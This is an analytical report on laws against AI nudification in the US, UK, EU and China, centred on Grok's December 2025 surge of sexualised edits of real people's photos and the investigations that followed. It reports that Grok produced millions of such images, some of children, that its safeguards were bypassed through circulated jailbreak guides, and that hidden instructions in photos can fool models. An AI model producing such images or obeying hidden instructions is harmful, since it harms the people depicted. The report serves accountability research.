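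Binding rules on AI therefore come mostly from the states, which can legislate unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation against developers of the most advanced models. The law targets catastrophic risks such as mass-casualty weapons, so it offers little protection to people depicted in fakes.

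Most state laws on sexual deepfakes punish the person who makes or shares the picture. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* reports that Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at the operators of nudification tools. *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) says that the Texas law holds the owner of a website or app liable for knowing that the person depicted had not consented, or for failing to remove the picture promptly once told. Unlike the Texas law, Minnesota's gives no defence to an owner who did not know and who acted quickly once told.

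### What Minnesota's House File 1606 forbids

*CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, enacted by the Minnesota Legislature, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or doing it for them. Nudifying means altering or generating an image of an identifiable individual to show an intimate part that the original image did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that individual. The law also bans advertising such services.

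The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. People depicted can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

If a photo editor's filters let 1,000 forbidden pictures through, its provider could still argue under the EU ban that the safeguards were adequate. Under the Minnesota law, the provider could face a penalty of up to $500 million if all the requests came from that state. xAI similarly calculated in its lawsuit that 100,000 images would cost a company $50 billion, TechSpot reported. A court could impose far less than these maximums, but the law contains no formula for deciding how much less.

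The law exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", defined as a substantial application of individual skill and judgment in controlling the output. This protects traditional editing software, in which a person has to make a fake by hand. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a generator that refuses ordinary requests but can be jailbroken with an elaborate prompt. Its provider could argue that only a skilled user can nudify a picture with it, but that argument would weaken once someone posted the prompt online for others to copy.

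### The free speech dispute

xAI, whose image generator is called Grok Imagine, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The company does not dispute that the state may ban the distribution of fake nude images made without consent. Its complaint is that the law covers far more than that, including pictures to which the person depicted agreed and even pictures that people make of themselves. Levy and Ortutay report that xAI also objects to the lack of a "safe harbor" for companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse.

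One of xAI's examples is a picture that President Trump posted of himself, the vice president and several cabinet members in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. According to Griffith (2026), in *Elon Musk’s AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban*, xAI argues that the men's bare chests count because the breast is an "intimate part" under the law.

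Much depends on how strictly the courts examine the law. If the law restricts speech because of its content, the state must normally show that it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. If the law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, the state need only show that it serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

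In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the law regulates a tool rather than a message, and that xAI has no free speech claim of its own because users create the pictures. It also argues that xAI cannot speak for users who make nudified images, since xAI's own terms forbid making them and the company has sued some of those users. The state says xAI can turn off the nudification feature without disabling the rest of the product.

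The state argues that existing laws are not enough because they work only after someone has made a picture. Victims can have a picture removed only if they find it and the platform it is on has a removal process. Prosecution requires the police to identify a human offender within the state's reach, and more than half of victims do not know who made the picture. One woman told legislators that a man she had trusted for over 20 years had made fake sexual pictures of her and more than 80 other women.

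xAI says it suspended over 50,000 accounts and made over 70,000 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, leading to 244 arrests. The company presents these figures as proof that it enforces its rules, while the state presents them as proof that account suspensions do not stop the abuse. The figures support both points, but neither side has shown what share of hostile requests succeed, which would be the best evidence of how well the safeguards work.

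The state's answers on lawful pictures are weaker. It argues that parody is safe because a reasonable person would not take it for real, but many satirical AI pictures look real even when the scene is absurd. On consent, it replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one with a camera. It also accepts that someone who wants a shirtless picture of a politician may have to make it by hand in a program such as Photoshop, which amounts to admitting that the law restricts how people make some lawful pictures.

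Minnesota also interprets its law as covering more than nudity. Under that interpretation, the ban applies when a generator shows a fully dressed man in swimming trunks, because he did not choose to present himself that way. The EU ban does not cover comparable pictures of women in bikinis. Minnesota therefore protects people from a kind of humiliation that EU legislators did not address, but its law will be harder to defend as a narrow measure against sexual abuse.

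Civil liberties advocates disagree about the law. The ACLU of Minnesota supported the bill in February (*HF 1606*, 2026). Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, a page of posts on the technology site Techdirt, condemns nudification apps but calls the law overbroad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional".

Minnesota would answer much of xAI's complaint by adding an exception for consent and a defence for reasonable safeguards, both of which the EU ban has. But it would then face the same difficulty as the EU in deciding which safeguards are reasonable.

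### Two refusals and a one-sentence order

US District Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July, the day before the law took effect. He then set a hearing for 19 August on xAI's request to suspend the law for the rest of the case (Frank, 2026).

He refused that request too, on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". xAI sued almost three months after the governor signed the law, and the judge took this delay as a strong sign that the company did not fear irreparable harm.

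xAI had also changed its product by then. According to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, the company said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, and the judge took the change into account. A company in this position has an awkward choice. If it complies while it sues, large penalties become unlikely and its case for urgent help weakens. If it does not comply, it risks the penalties.

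MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that Judge Frank called the questions about the law's constitutionality "complex" and left them for later in the case. The state had also asked him to dismiss the lawsuit.

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Courts usually consider who is likely to win before they grant such an order, so it is a bad sign for the state. Without reasons, though, nobody can tell whether the judges were troubled by the missing consent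 exception, the size of the penalties or something else.

The lawsuit names only the attorney general, so the order may not stop victims from bringing their own claims. Earlier cases offer little guidance on the final result. Levy and Ortutay note that courts blocked California's law on election deepfakes, while Minnesota's election law has so far survived a challenge from another of Musk's companies.

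### Federal efforts to override state law

A victory for xAI would remove one state's law, but the Trump administration and some members of Congress want to restrict state AI laws more widely. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them.

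Congress can override a state law, and a court can strike it down or hold that it conflicts with federal law, but an executive order cannot repeal it. In November 2026, Mills still described US obligations as fragmented by state and sector.

The December order said the draft federal law should leave state child-safety rules in place. A ban on generating child abuse material would easily fit that exception. House File 1606 protects adults as well as children, so only part of it might survive such a law. If the federal law overrode state rules without requiring safeguards of its own, adult victims' main remedy would be to have pictures removed after publication.

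### Criminal offences and platform duties in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create a realistic fake intimate image of an adult, or to ask for one, without that adult's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The offence took effect in February 2026 and applies even if the offender never shares the image. An older offence covers sharing intimate images, including fakes. The definition of an intimate state includes being covered only by underwear, so it covers some pictures that the EU ban does not.

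These offences specify what a user must not do but set no requirements for the generator. The police must find each user and prove what they asked for. The government therefore decided to act against tools as well. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material. In December 2025 ministers announced a similar offence of creating or supplying nudification tools.

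A law against tools designed for nudification is easier to apply to an undressing app than to a general photo editor. If an editor has many lawful uses, prosecutors would struggle to show that its maker designed it to undress people, no matter how often users use it that way. The EU ban can apply to both the app and the editor.

The main UK law for companies is the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice with recommended measures and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, the operator of a nudification site, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages and another £5,000 for not answering a request for information. Neither fine was for the nudification service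 itself, which was harder to punish under the Act than the failure to keep children out.

The Act was written mainly for services where users share or search for content, so a chatbot that only creates pictures for its own user can fall outside its main duties. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all AI chatbots under the duties on illegal content. It also proposed requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, the same deadline as in the United States. Both changes needed new legislation. Ministers planned to use the Crime and Policing Bill, which was still in the House of Lords that month.

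Extending the Act to chatbots would let Ofcom inspect the companies that provide them, whereas the police now have to pursue individual users. Ofcom would still have to decide what those companies should test, because the Act requires "proportionate" measures, a term as open to interpretation as "adequate" in the EU rules.

### China's numeric tests

Of the three countries, China comes closest to setting a minimum standard that models must pass. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued rules for generative AI services that offer text, pictures, sound or video to the public. A state-run standards committee, TC260, writes the technical detail, including GB/T 45654-2025, which has set basic security requirements for these services since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than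 mandatory, but a provider that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to follow it.

The standard grew out of a technical document that the committee published in February 2024. That document lists 31 risks, tells providers to build banks of test questions and sets these thresholds:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
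| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers across all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last threshold limits excessive caution, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse everything. Neither the EU ban nor the Minnesota law measures this problem. But the state also decides which subjects belong in each bank. The first group of risks includes undermining national unity and harming the country's image, so the test that checks for violent or obscene content also enforces political censorship.

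Because the test uses a sample, a model can meet a fixed threshold by chance. A model that would refuse only 93 per cent of forbidden questions in the long run has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching 95 per cent on a sample of 300. The 90 per cent threshold for acceptable answers is also lenient for security purposes. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of producing forbidden content, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

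The rules cover image services and require companies to check pictures in the training data. But the committee designed its question banks around prompts and answers, and the thresholds include no separate rate for edited photographs of real people or for instructions hidden in an image. A company could meet every threshold and still sell an insurer an app that approves a claim because it followed instructions hidden in a photograph.

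Consent matters less for filtering in China than in Europe because China bans pornography in general, so a filter can block all of it whether or not the person depicted agreed. For edits to faces and voices, Chinese rules from 2023 require providers to prompt the user to inform the person depicted and obtain their separate consent. Like the consent checkboxes on nudification sites, this prompt does not prove that the person agreed.

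### Filing, labels and sanctions in China

A provider must assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion and file the service with the authorities before launch. The provider submits its test results and question banks to the provincial office of the CAC, which can run its own tests before the national office decides. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed this process. Another 105 apps had used a simpler registration for products that run on a model already on file. The developer of such an app does not have to repeat the whole procedure, but the authorities may look less closely at what the app does with the model's answers.

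Since 1 September 2025, China has required providers to put a visible label on generated images and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 requires the letters of a visible label to be at least 5 per cent as high as the picture's shortest side. On a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high, the letters must be at least 50 pixels high, which an inspector can measure on screen. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label but must accept responsibility for it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

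Platforms that distribute content must look for the hidden labels and add warnings to pictures they suspect are artificial. Several companies are therefore responsible for the same picture, so if a label is lost at one stage, the next company may restore it. A forger can still crop out the visible label and delete the hidden one.

In April 2026, according to Mills, the CAC told local authorities to act against the video editor Jianying, the image and video generator Jimeng AI and the chat app Maoxiang, all owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, for failing to meet the labelling rules. The authorities issued warnings and correction orders. Mills reports no fines, although in January an amended cybersecurity law had raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). For a company of ByteDance's size, the threat of an app suspension is probably a stronger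 incentive than a fine that size.

### What each country gains and gives up

| | Who writes the requirement | How exact it is | Who checks | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Congress | Removal in 48 hours, no standard for generators | FTC | Reminder and warning letters |
| Minnesota | State legislature | No nudified image allowed, no safeguard standard | Attorney general, and victims through the courts | On hold since 2 October 2026 |
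| UK | Parliament, with codes from Ofcom | Detailed offences, general duties for platforms | Police and Ofcom | A fine for a nudification site over age checks |
| China | CAC and the state-run standards committee | Numeric thresholds and label sizes | CAC and its local offices | Orders and warnings over labels |

The most exact requirements are the easiest to check, but they cover only part of the harm. An FTC investigator can establish whether a platform met the 48-hour removal deadline, and a Chinese inspector can measure a label, but neither check shows how readily a generator produces nude images of real people. Minnesota's rule is also exact, because a single forbidden image is a violation. The attorney general does not have to argue about failure rates, but the rule treats careful and careless providers alike until a court sets the penalty.

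Minnesota's governor signed the bill just eleven weeks after a House committee heard it, but the state could enforce the law for only about two months before the appeals court intervened. Britain's offence of creating intimate images took more than seven months to come into force after Parliament passed it. China published its labelling rules in March 2025 and applied them less than six months later, partly because no Chinese court was likely to suspend them on free speech grounds.

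The same lack of independent review makes China's system hard to examine from outside. People can read the standards, but not a provider's answers to the test questions or an official's reasons for rejecting a service. A company that thinks a political question does not belong in the test bank has little chance to say so publicly. In Minnesota, anyone can read the victims' testimony, xAI's objections and the state's replies, although the order that now matters most contains no explanation.

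Protecting speech also has a downside for victims. While the appeal continues, Minnesota's attorney general cannot use the law against a tool that digitally undresses people, even when publishing the resulting image would be illegal. The UK avoids some of this conflict by punishing the creation of a particular image without consent, which leaves lawful uses of the tool alone. But a woman who never learns that a colleague has made a fake image of her cannot report him, and the police are unlikely to find it without her help.

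## The Grok investigations

In January 2026, authorities in Europe, Asia and North America had to apply laws like these to xAI's chatbot Grok. People can use Grok privately through its app and website, or publicly on X, the social network that xAI also owned, where Grok's account replies to users' posts. In late December 2025, that account began editing photographs to remove people's clothing when users asked.

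### A one-click editor on a public network

Elon Musk had just announced a feature that let X users edit any picture on the platform with one click. Anyone could ask Grok to alter a posted photograph of a woman to show her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

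A user of a nudification site has to find the site, upload a photograph and share the result elsewhere. On X, a single request replaced all three steps. Conger and colleagues compare the total with the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, held at its peak in 2023. A sexual video is usually much more explicit than a bikini picture, so the comparison is better evidence of Grok's reach than of how severe each image was.

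### Estimating the number of sexualised images

The most widely quoted estimate, about 3 million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X. CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X over 11 days. An AI tool flagged 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as realistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids.

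The researchers also used AI to find sexualised images of children, then checked by eye that each person was clearly under 18. They found 101 such images in their sample, which scales up to about 23,000 overall.

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model detected women, the other classified images as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), came out on 5 January, before the surge had ended.

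| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the estimate | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | No total estimated |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | Over 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised people of any age or sex | Sexualised women | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53%, of whom 81% appeared to be women |
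| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million | None |

The gap between the two totals can mostly be explained by the periods they cover and whether they count only women. If CCDH's 65 per cent held for the 4.4 million images in the shorter period, the total would be about 2.9 million. If 81 per cent of those images showed women, as in AI Forensics' data, it would fall to about 2.3 million. The remaining difference could easily come from the stricter judgement behind the lower figure, which the reporters call conservative. AI Forensics' percentages also imply that about 43 per cent of all images showed women in minimal attire, which is close to the reporters' 41 per cent.

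Sampling error hardly affects CCDH's total, because 20,000 images are enough to estimate the sexualised share to within one percentage point. Mistakes by the AI tool matter more. CCDH reports an F1 score of 95 per cent for the tool, which combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool found. A tool with that score could still overcount or undercount by about a tenth, which would put the total between 2.7 and 3.3 million. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

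None of these figures counts victims or illegal pictures. CCDH did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so its total may include pictures of invented people, pictures that people requested of themselves, and edits of photographs that were already sexual. Its definition also includes ordinary swimwear, which the EU's later ban does not cover. The figure for children calls for the same caution. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates the evidence because 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some of the pictures may not meet the legal definition.

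Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in the same sample were still public on 15 January, at least a week after Grok posted them. This smaller number may be more useful to a regulator, because platforms have a legal duty to remove illegal images quickly and it is evidence of how quickly X acted.

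### What X changed and how it defended itself

X first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Criminal law partly supports this, because a person who asks for an intimate fake may be committing an offence. But suspending that person does not remove a picture that Grok has already posted or explain why Grok fulfilled so many of these requests.

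On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. France's ambassador for AI, Clara Chappaz, called the paid version a "scam", according to Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026). Payment records may help the police identify offenders, but the restriction does not protect people from images made by subscribers.

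On 14 January, X went further and announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private.

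Later reports suggest that the safeguards remained incomplete. In June the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. In September the Canadian Center for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, *X continues to host CSAM content*, 2026). These findings show that the safeguards still failed, but they don't measure how often, as an attack success rate would.

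xAI has kept to the argument that the user is at fault. In July it sued a user whom it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, as Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports. Musk has also denied knowing of any "naked underage images" made by Grok, according to Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*. That denial is narrower than it sounds. A sexualised picture of a child in a bikini would count in CCDH's estimate without being naked, so the estimate and the denial could both be accurate.

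In financial disclosures made as it prepared to go public, SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports. Those risks include private lawsuits and action by regulators.

### Who acted, and under which law

| Authority | First formal step | Law | What had followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | 2 January | Criminal law | Search of X's office, then transfer to investigating judges |
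| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocks in place by 11 January | National rules on online services | Access restored within about three weeks |
| Ofcom, UK | 12 January | Online Safety Act | Narrowed in October, still open |
| California attorney general | 14 January | State law | A letter two days later demanding that xAI stop |
| European Commission | 26 January | Digital Services Act | No decision |
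| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK | 3 February | Data protection law | No decision known |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | 17 February | Data protection law | No decision known |

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest because they blocked access to Grok before negotiating. They restored it once X had promised more safeguards. A block puts immediate pressure on a company, but it also shuts out lawful users, and lifting it depends on promises that outsiders cannot easily check.

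The French case has gone furthest towards holding individuals responsible. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X when two members of parliament complained to them about the deepfakes. itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reports that the prosecutors added the complaint to that investigation, and that the offence carries up to two years in prison and a fine of €60,000. French police and the EU police agency Europol searched X's Paris office on 3 February. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), the suspected offences also include boosting far-right extremist content. A conviction could therefore be for an offence unrelated to the images.

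Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutors announced that investigating judges would take over. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) says they asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. This status may lead to a trial but is not a finding of guilt. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) describes a book in which Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for this step against Musk in late August.

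California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January, one of the few early actions aimed directly at the company that made Grok. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's media group, cites the investigation in its assessment of Grok's risks.

Two European authorities are examining the same images as a privacy matter, since editing a photograph of an identifiable person is a use of personal data. The Irish regulator is investigating X because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that a Commission case under the Digital Services Act stops national regulators from enforcing that Act over the same suspected breaches. The Irish inquiry can continue because it falls under a different law.

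### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not xAI

Ofcom asked X for an explanation on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to reply and opened its case on 12 January. The case covered the images that Grok's account posted on X (Ofcom, 2026). It excluded the making of similar images in the separate Grok app because of how the Online Safety Act defines the services it regulates.

If a man asks Grok's account on X for a fake sexual image of a colleague, the image appears in a public post. X is a "user-to-user" service, meaning that users can encounter what others share there. X therefore has to assess the risk of illegal images, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing them, and remove them quickly once it knows about them. Ofcom can investigate whether X has done so.

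Now suppose he uploads the same photograph to the Grok app, which uses the same model. The generated picture goes only to him, so nobody has shared it with another user. Grok does not need to search the internet to make it, so it is not search content either. The Act's duties on illegal content therefore do not apply.

The Act's requirement for age checks on pornographic material, which Ofcom enforced against Itai Tech's nudification site, might also apply. But the man is an adult and passes the check, so it doesn't protect the woman in the picture.

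Ofcom (2026) concluded on 3 February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It kept asking xAI about risks and considered a separate case over age checks. If the man later posts his picture on X, X's duties apply to the post, but xAI still has no duty under the Act for making the picture.

Other UK laws cover part of the gap in the Online Safety Act. The ICO is investigating both X and xAI over the development and use of Grok. It is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Both questions apply whether or not anyone shared the image. The person who made the image could also face prosecution under the new offence of creating such an image. But a regulator can require better safeguards from a chatbot's maker only if the law places a duty on the maker. The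 government's plan to extend the Act to all chatbots, reported by City AM, would create that duty, though it would not normally apply to images made before it took effect.

### The risk reports that left Grok out

The Digital Services Act also applies to Grok through X. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission could not act directly against Grok in January because the AI Act was not yet fully in force. X, however, is a "very large online platform", the Digital Services Act's category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35, such a platform must assess and reduce the serious risks its service creates (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

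The platform must assess those risks in writing every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists both duties as part of the case. It also names gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being among the risks X should have considered.

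The second duty could be easier to enforce. The Commission has to judge which safeguards would have been reasonable before it can show that X did too little to reduce a risk. It can show that X skipped an assessment mainly by establishing that Grok's features were important enough to need one and that X did not send one. heise online reports that X had not assessed the risks before it integrated Grok.

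Vergnolle, a legal scholar, read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One report called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a "low risk item". The reports' discussion of protecting minors mostly concerned age checks and children's access to the platform, not pictures that others might make of them.

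She argues that the companies' legal and technical links make Grok either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its reports. X could fairly reply that the one-click editor did not exist when it wrote those reports, but the duty to assess a new feature before launch is meant for this situation. That reply would also not explain why the reports left out the chatbot, which had been on X since 2023.

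IT-Online reports that the Commission sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, including some about antisemitic posts from the middle of that year. X therefore knew that the Commission saw Grok as a possible risk more than three months before the editing feature became widely used.

The Commission's €200 million fine against the shopping platform Temu in the first half of 2026 suggests how it may treat a missing assessment. Sarah K explains in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. If a vague assessment breaks the law, X will struggle to defend having none, provided the Commission agrees that the reports should have covered Grok.

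Oversight of Grok failed in the UK and the EU for different reasons. Parliament had not given Ofcom a duty to enforce against the standalone chatbot. In the EU, according to Vergnolle, the duty existed for Grok on X, but X decided what its own reports should cover and nobody corrected it in time. New legislation can solve the British problem, while solving the European one depends more on whether the Commission reads the reports critically and asks what is missing.

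Vergnolle therefore questions whether new rules, such as the EU ban, are the best response when the existing ones have not been vigorously enforced. Her point is strong for Grok on X but weaker for the many small nudification sites, which fall far below the size threshold for the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties. The Commission can also apply those duties to a chatbot in its own right. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that it did so for ChatGPT in August, but Grok was not among the services named.

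### What eleven months of procedure produced

X introduced its main restrictions within about two weeks of the surge. By then Ofcom had only just opened its case and the Commission had not opened one. Public anger, the blocks in Asia and the threat of investigation coincided, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Regulators influenced X in those weeks through letters and announcements, without having proved a breach.

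The formal cases have moved much more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that on 14 October the regulator was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional notice, in which it would set out a suspected breach and invite X to respond. Ofcom had decided to focus on X's duties over illegal content and to set aside those on protecting children from harmful material, without reaching a finding on them.

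The investigation did lead to one repair. Ofcom found that, under certain conditions, users who had not proved they were adults could still see some pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this immediately, but the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation.

Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices under its control, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation. An audit at that time could show whether the new restrictions worked, but not what Grok had done before 14 January. The October update contains no results on Grok. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the promises X made to Ofcom in May about hate and terror content were separate from the Grok case.

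Ofcom had warned in February that such cases typically take months. It must give a company a full opportunity to respond, and it says a fair process makes decisions "robust, effective" and more likely to stand. X could challenge a decision, as it has done with the Commission's first fine against it. The Commission imposed that fine, €120 million for breaches of transparency rules, in December 2025 after a two-year investigation. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul it, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

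Eleven months is not especially slow by the Commission's usual standards. On 3 December 2026 it published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Meta can still reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. At the same pace, the Commission would publish preliminary findings on Grok in the late summer of 2028.

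Careful procedure is a good reason to take time over a fine, which punishes past conduct, but a weaker reason to delay stopping ongoing harm. Both regulators have faster powers to stop such harm. The Commission can order temporary measures in urgent cases, and Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from it. Ofcom says the law reserves blocking for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. X's changes in January made such a case harder to argue, even though they were partial and did not cover the app or website.

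According to Vergnolle, the Commission had still not decided its case as of 3 December. Ofcom aims to publish another update before the end of 2026. If that update is a provisional notice, X will have the right to respond to it, so a final decision before 2027 is very unlikely.

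## Who answers for a model supplied by another company

X and xAI belonged to the same group when Grok's account began editing photographs to undress people, yet Ofcom could investigate only X. It is harder to determine who is responsible when the product and the model come from unrelated companies, as they do in the motor insurer's claims app. The insurer is accountable to its customers and its supervisor, but only the AI company can change the model that analyses the photographs.

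This arrangement leaves four gaps. The insurer cannot inspect the model, so it doesn't know how the model fails (information). It cannot repair the failures it does find (control). The supplier's terms leave the insurer with most of the losses (contract), and the insurer's regulator may have no power over the supplier (reach). Closing one gap does not close the others, so an insurer with excellent test results may still be stuck with a weakness its supplier has no plans to fix.

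### What the integrator cannot see

Customers can usually send requests to a closed model but can't examine its parameters or training data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms, as published in 2025, also forbade customers to reverse-engineer the service. The insurer can test its app from the outside, but it has to guess why a particular photograph fooled the model.

Records are incomplete too. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company using a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, typically cannot see the supplier's logs. If a claim goes wrong, the insurer can see the photograph it sent and the answer it received, but not whether any of the supplier's filters flagged a problem.

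Some integrators do not know whose model they use. Microsoft has sold its Copilot assistant with an OpenAI GPT model inside it, so a firm that builds on Copilot may have a contract with Microsoft but not with OpenAI. In longer supply chains, Schnurr writes, the maker of the final product may be unable to identify all its suppliers. A supplier may also not know that a hospital is using its model.

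AI companies have good reason to keep some of this secret because a detailed description of a weakness helps attackers. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give the most sensitive information to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the integrator. But a failure rate alone would help attackers very little. If the insurer knew that a model obeys 3 per cent of the instructions hidden in photographs, it could plan for that without anyone learning how to write one.

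### What the AI Act makes suppliers disclose

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, integration requirements and training data. Providers must supply it without waiting for a request and keep it up to date.

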